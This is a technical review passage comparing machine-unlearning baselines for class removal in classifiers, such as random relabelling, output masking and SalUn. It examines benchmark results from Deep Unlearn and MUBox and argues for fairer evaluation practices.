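The average distance from the retrained network's predictions on the forgotten images was 0.090 for random labels, 0.048 for gradient ascent and 0.023 for reweighting with two layers. These values seem too low for the usual scale. If a retrained network gives truck a probability of 0.9 and a relabelled one gives each of the nine classes a probability of one ninth, the distance is 0.79. The paper may scale the measure differently, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the values.

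A network can still contain a class even when its outputs suggest it has forgotten the class. Dehghani and colleagues found that DELETE left a forget accuracy of zero on CIFAR-10, but their image-free test raised it to 95.19%, compared with 71.57% for random labels. DELETE's reweighted target comes from the original network's predictions for each forgotten image, and the easiest way to reproduce those predictions is to keep the features behind them.

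## How papers use the two baselines

### How random labels became a standard comparison

As early as 2019, Golatkar and colleagues compared zeroing, which hides a class, with training on random labels. A year later, Graves and colleagues presented relabelling as an unlearning method in its own right. Later papers differ on whom to credit. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* cites Golatkar and colleagues, while Mirlach and colleagues cite Graves and colleagues. In 2023, Li and Ghosh were still proposing a form of relabelling as a new method.

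By 2024 random labels were a routine baseline. *Deep Unlearn* lists them as one of three classical baselines, along with gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, and reports that most new methods had been compared only with these three. In 2025 Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny included random labels in a longer list of baselines, alongside newer methods such as SalUn.

Zeroing has a less consistent history, partly because it has no agreed name. Golatkar and colleagues call it hiding, Baumhauer and colleagues treat row deletion as the naive form of filtration, and other papers call it masking or pruning, so a search for "zeroing" would miss most of this work.

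A few papers report both baselines in one experiment. Golatkar and colleagues compared random labels with hiding the class, Chang and colleagues with zeroing hidden units, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues with deleting an output row. In the first two papers, zeroing came about as close to the retrained model's accuracy as random labels did, or closer. In the third, both methods left the class easy to recover from the features. Random labels took more computation than zeroing in these papers, without a clear gain.

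### A floor for new methods

Papers most often use a baseline as a minimum that any new method should beat. Masking is hard to use this way for class removal, because its accuracy is already so close to the retrained model's that there is very little room for improvement. Random labels are much easier to beat, especially without retained images. A paper that compares its method only with random labels can therefore report a large improvement even if the method does worse than masking on the same accuracy measures.

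### A demonstration that forget accuracy falls easily

Crude methods can also produce low forget accuracy, so it is weak evidence of unlearning. Masking is the clearest example because it leaves the features unchanged. A damaged network can also have low forget accuracy. When Almudévar and Ortega added increasing noise to the output rows that their method uses in place of retained images, retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 71.5%, while forget accuracy stayed near zero.

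*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) reports more extreme cases. Two of the methods tested for removing a CIFAR-10 class reached a forget accuracy of zero, with test accuracies of 10.00% and 9.80%. The resulting networks no longer worked as classifiers, yet ranking the methods by forget accuracy alone would place these two joint first.

### SalUn, which builds on random labels

*SalUn* (2023) adds one idea to random labelling, which is to update only the weights that seem most relevant to the forget set. The procedure has four steps:

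1. Compute the slope of the ordinary loss on the forget set, with its true labels, for every weight. Call the slope for weight $i$ $g_i$.
2. Rank the weights by the size of $g_i$, ignoring its sign, and select a fixed share from the top, such as half. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for the others.
3. Give the forget images random wrong labels.
4. Train on these images and the retained images together, but multiply each weight's update by its mask value.

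If $L$ is the random-label loss with retained images included, each training step is

$$\theta_i \;\to\; \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Suppose four weights have slopes of 0.9, −0.05, −0.6 and 0.1 in the first step. A mask that selects the half with the steepest slopes is (1, 0, 1, 0). If the random labels then give slopes of −0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ changes the weights by 0.05, 0, −0.02 and 0. The second weight has the largest slope under the random labels, but the mask freezes it.

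The mask is based on the idea that some weights hold more information about the class than others. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* tests this by comparing SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping the starting network, loss, learning rate and number of epochs the same. The experiments remove each CIFAR-10 class in turn from ResNet-18, with three random seeds.

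All three versions reached a forget accuracy of 0.0%. To measure how much of the class remained, the paper averages the feature vectors of five forget-class images and checks whether other images of that class lie closest to this average. The table gives the percentage that do.

| Model | Forget-class images recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 |
| Random mask | 93.9 |
| No mask | 93.6 |
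| Retrained model | 41.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 |

The choice of weights did not visibly change what remained in the network. A fourth mask, based on the Fisher importance that selective synaptic dampening uses, gave 93.4%. This recovery test is uninformative on CIFAR-100, because the retrained model scores 25.5% and the three versions score between 25.5% and 27.4%. But the three versions were also equivalent on CIFAR-100 when tested with a linear classifier trained on the features, differing by at most 0.6 points.

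The paper offers two explanations. First, before any mask is applied, about 99% of the squared gradient from the random labels on CIFAR-10 is in the later layers, so every version mostly changes the same part of the network. Second, the masks are barely specific to a class. The paper measures the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. For masks that each select half the weights, the overlap expected by chance is 0.333. Masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes overlap by 0.397, and a mask for the forget class overlaps by 0.395 with a mask computed from retained images.

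These measurements concern what stays in the features, so SalUn's mask could still protect retained accuracy, although tests without retained images gave mixed evidence for that. When a new method beats SalUn, the comparison doesn't show whether the mask mattered, so the table should also include random labels without a mask. Mirlach and colleagues include SalUn but not plain random labels, which is a pity because they specifically criticise random labelling for making a model worse instead of making it behave as if it had never seen the images.

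Some more elaborate methods also include a step similar to zeroing. Masked Small Gradients, a leading entry in the 2023 NeurIPS contest, resets some convolutional weights to new initial values and then trains on the retained images. *Deep Unlearn* ranked this method first on both of the paper's main measures.

### Random labels in Deep Unlearn

In 2024, *Deep Unlearn* tested 18 methods to find out which were reliable. It used five datasets and two network designs, ResNet-18 and the small Vision Transformer TinyViT. It tested one dataset with ResNet-18 only, which left nine combinations. For each combination, it unlearned from ten original models with different starting weights. It tuned every method equally, with three searches of 100 settings each.

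The forget set was a random 10% of the training images, so the results don't directly apply to class removal. The benchmark measures accuracy by how far the unlearned model departs from the retrained one:

$$\text{RetDev} = \left|\frac{A_r}{A_r^*}-1\right| + \left|\frac{A_f}{A_f^*}-1\right| + \left|\frac{A_t}{A_t^*}-1\right|$$

Here $A_r$, $A_f$ and $A_t$ are the unlearned model's accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, and the starred values are the retrained model's. The other main measure is a membership inference test. For each combination, a clustering program sorts the methods into best, average and worst groups, and the ranking depends on how often a method falls in each group. The table gives these counts for five of the methods.

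| Method | Accuracy: best / average / worst | Membership test: best / average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 8 / 1 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 |
| SalUn | 6 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 3 / 0 |
| Random labels | 5 / 4 / 0 | 6 / 2 / 1 |
| Gradient ascent with retained images | 5 / 4 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 4 / 4 |

Gradient ascent also failed to produce usable models for one combination. Random labels ranked fifth on accuracy and fourth on the membership test. Tied methods share a rank, and eight methods placed above random labels on each measure, so random labels finished around the middle of the field. They did better on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where their deviation from the retrained model was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for SalUn and 0.04 for the best method.

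*Deep Unlearn* warns that comparing a new method only with gradient ascent or random labels is inadequate, and recommends gradient ascent with retained images as a stronger baseline. Its results justify replacing plain gradient ascent, but they don't show that the recommended method is stronger than random labels. The two methods tied on accuracy, and random labels ranked one place higher on the membership test. Further training on the retain set, which is just as simple, was the strongest classical baseline, although it was weak at forgetting a whole class in several experiments described earlier.

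### Random labels in MUBox

MUBox covers 23 methods (two exact and 21 approximate), six scenarios and 11 measures. The scenarios include removing a whole class, part of a class, and random images from all classes. Its "Random labels" category contains SalUn, Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding, but not plain random labelling. The row called "Amnesiac" refers to the method of Graves and colleagues that subtracts stored weight changes, not their relabelling method. The subtraction method's test accuracy after class removal was 57.67%, so confusing the two would make relabelling look far worse than it is.

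The table gives the results, in percent, for removing the airplane class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy covers all ten classes, so even a perfect unlearned model loses about nine points. MUBox doesn't include masking, so the last row is a calculation from its figures for the original model, which classified 93.24% of test images and all the training images correctly. Masking can lower test accuracy by at most ten points, because only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are airplanes.

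| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy on retain set | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 84.15 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| SalUn | 84.33 | 100.00 | 3.48 |
| Boundary Shrink | 83.05 | 98.20 | 21.76 |
| Boundary Expanding | 83.36 | 98.40 | 23.68 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.81 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Original with airplane masked | at least 83.24 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

SalUn came close to the retrained model, but models from the other two relabelling methods still recognised more than a fifth of the forget set. Masking matches or nearly matches every other entry in the table on these three measures, without any training.

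Relabelling methods were less consistent when the forget set wasn't a whole class. When it was 1,000 of the 5,000 airplanes, the retrained model classified 93.40% of those 1,000 correctly and SalUn classified 100.00%. Boundary Shrink forgot far too much, classifying only 22.50% correctly. When the forget set was 1,000 images from all classes, Boundary Shrink forgot nothing, classifying every image correctly, while the retrained model classified 90.10% correctly.

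SalUn's result for the 1,000 airplanes also exposes a weakness in the membership tests. The network still labelled every image correctly, but random labels had lowered its confidence, so a test based on confidence classified 99.30% of the images as ones the network had never trained on. The figure for the retrained model was 13.70%.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on SalUn, found the same pattern in a different experiment in *Challenging Forgets*. They searched CIFAR-10 for the 10% of training images that are hardest to forget. After random labelling, the network misclassified only 1.93% of these images, but the membership test classified 96.70% of them as never used in training. The retrained model misclassified none of them, and the test classified none of them as never used in training. Fan and colleagues conclude that relabelling gives a false sense of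 successful forgetting on such images.

Their test favours methods that change the network very little, though. If the retrained model behaves the same as the original on the forget set, leaving the network unchanged nearly matches it. Continuing to train only the last few layers gave an average gap from the retrained model of 0.08 points on the hardest images. On random images the gap was 4.36 points, almost the same as the 4.38 for random labels.

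### Reading one comparison closely

*Delete and Retain* (December 2025) calls random relabelling the state-of-the-art baseline for removing a class from a document classifier, but it lacks a control that could matter a great deal. Its classifier is a single layer of output rows applied to word frequencies, so there are no hidden features that could preserve the class.

The paper's own method starts with a single update meant to cancel the influence of the removed class's documents. The program then zeroes the removed class's output and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, which amounts to masking. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last row isn't in the paper, but follows from the original model's accuracy.

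| Model | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all classes | 93.58 | 92.14 | 98.33 |
| Retrained, retained classes | 93.73 | 95.65 | 98.43 |
| Random labels, retained classes | 83.45 | 84.58 | 88.46 |
| Paper's method, retained classes | 93.15 | 95.04 | 97.55 |
| Original with output masked, retained classes | at least 93.24 | at least 89.52 | at least 98.20 |

To get the last row, suppose there are $K$ classes with equally many test documents and the original model has an overall accuracy of $A$ percent. The removed class can account for at most 100% accuracy on its own documents, so accuracy on the others is at least

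$$\frac{KA - 100}{K-1}$$

Masking can only raise this figure, so on 20 Newsgroups and DBPedia-14, masking alone would have retained slightly more accuracy than the full method, whichever class the researchers removed. The update therefore doesn't account for the paper's gain of about 10 points over random labels on those two datasets. AG News has only four classes, which makes the bound too loose to show whether the same is true there.

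Masking also explains the method's choice of new labels. The paper assigns each removed document to the class that the original model ranked second, which is the class that model predicts once its first choice is masked. These labels matched the retrained model's for 88% to 90% of removed documents, but the comparison doesn't include the agreement rate for masking alone.

The update could still be worthwhile if it makes the removed documents harder to identify. The paper measures this with a membership test scored by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. For the removed class, the scores were:

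| Model | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBPedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.695 | 0.551 | 0.679 |
| Random labels | 0.553 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Paper's method | 0.511 | 0.516 | 0.509 |

The method improves on random labels by about 0.04 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.002 on AG News and 0.01 on DBPedia-14. (The paper's text gives about 0.65 for random labels on 20 Newsgroups, which would imply a much larger improvement than the table shows.) Masking may account for some of the drop from the original model's scores, because it removes the model's confidence in the deleted class, which would be the most useful information for the attack. The table doesn't include the original model with masking applied, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from the update.

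The published formula for the update also seems to have the wrong sign. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on the removed documents and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, the paper's derivation implies adding $H^{-1}g_c$ to the weights. The formula subtracts it, which would make the model fit the removed documents more closely. This may be only a misprint. If the code has the same error, forget accuracy can't reveal it, because masking sets forget accuracy to zero whichever sign is used.

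The relabelling baseline also looks weak. It scored 10.3, 11.1 and 10.0 points below the retrained model when the removed class made up roughly 5%, 25% and 7% of the documents, respectively. These losses are similar, although damage from wrong labels should depend on how many there are. The paper describes no tuning for this baseline, so poor settings could have caused much of the loss.

### What a fair comparison needs

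A fair comparison needs to give every method the same amount of tuning, because settings can matter more than the choice of method. For example, when Li and colleagues used selective synaptic dampening to remove 1,000 random images from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell to 50.14%. When Mirlach and colleagues used it to remove a random 10% from the same kind of network, every accuracy stayed the same as the original model's. MUBox takes its settings from each method's original paper. This treats every method by the same rule, but it favours those whose settings transfer better. Masked Small Gradients came first in *Deep Unlearn*, which tuned it for each task, but in MUBox it lost almost nine points of test accuracy when removing random images.

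Methods should also have access to the same data. Retained images often make a large difference to relabelling, so a method that trains on them should be compared with a version of random labelling that also trains on them. The same applies to other data. For example, Mirlach and colleagues set aside a tenth of the labelled images as examples of unseen data, and only their own method learns from them.

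Results for each class are necessary because an average can hide severe damage to one or two classes similar to the removed one. Results also depend on which class is removed, but MUBox removes only airplanes. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* removes each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and uses three seeds for each, which helps distinguish differences between methods from differences between runs.

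A retrained model provides the scores that an unlearning method should match. In MUBox, one method still recognised 85% of the airplanes it was supposed to forget after class removal. Its test accuracy was 90.67%, more than six points above the retrained model's, and without that reference it would look like the better classifier.

An output-masking control shows what a method achieves beyond no longer predicting the forgotten class. This matters most for methods that train towards the masked output, such as Wang and colleagues' method, because masking produces that output directly. The control takes one line of code and no training.

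Since masking does so well on accuracy, a paper that claims to erase a class also needs to test the internal features. The test should include the retrained model and, if possible, an untrained network. In the comparison of SalUn's masks on CIFAR-10, only the retrained model's much lower score showed that the unlearned model's features still held information about the class. On CIFAR-100, similar scores for the unlearned and retrained models were little evidence that the class had been erased, because an untrained network scored almost as high.

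### The case for crude baselines

Simple baselines are still worth keeping. Masking takes almost no compute, and its effect on every prediction can be calculated directly. Random labelling uses ordinary training code, so when it damages a class, a researcher can look for the cause in the labels, the learning rate or the missing retained images. There are many more possible causes when a method combines several losses with a mask.

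Simple methods are also easier to reproduce. Li and colleagues examined 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers and found code for only 28 of them, 12 of which gave full instructions for running it. Researchers can write a mask or a random-label loop without the original code, then check whether a published baseline score was as good as it should have been.
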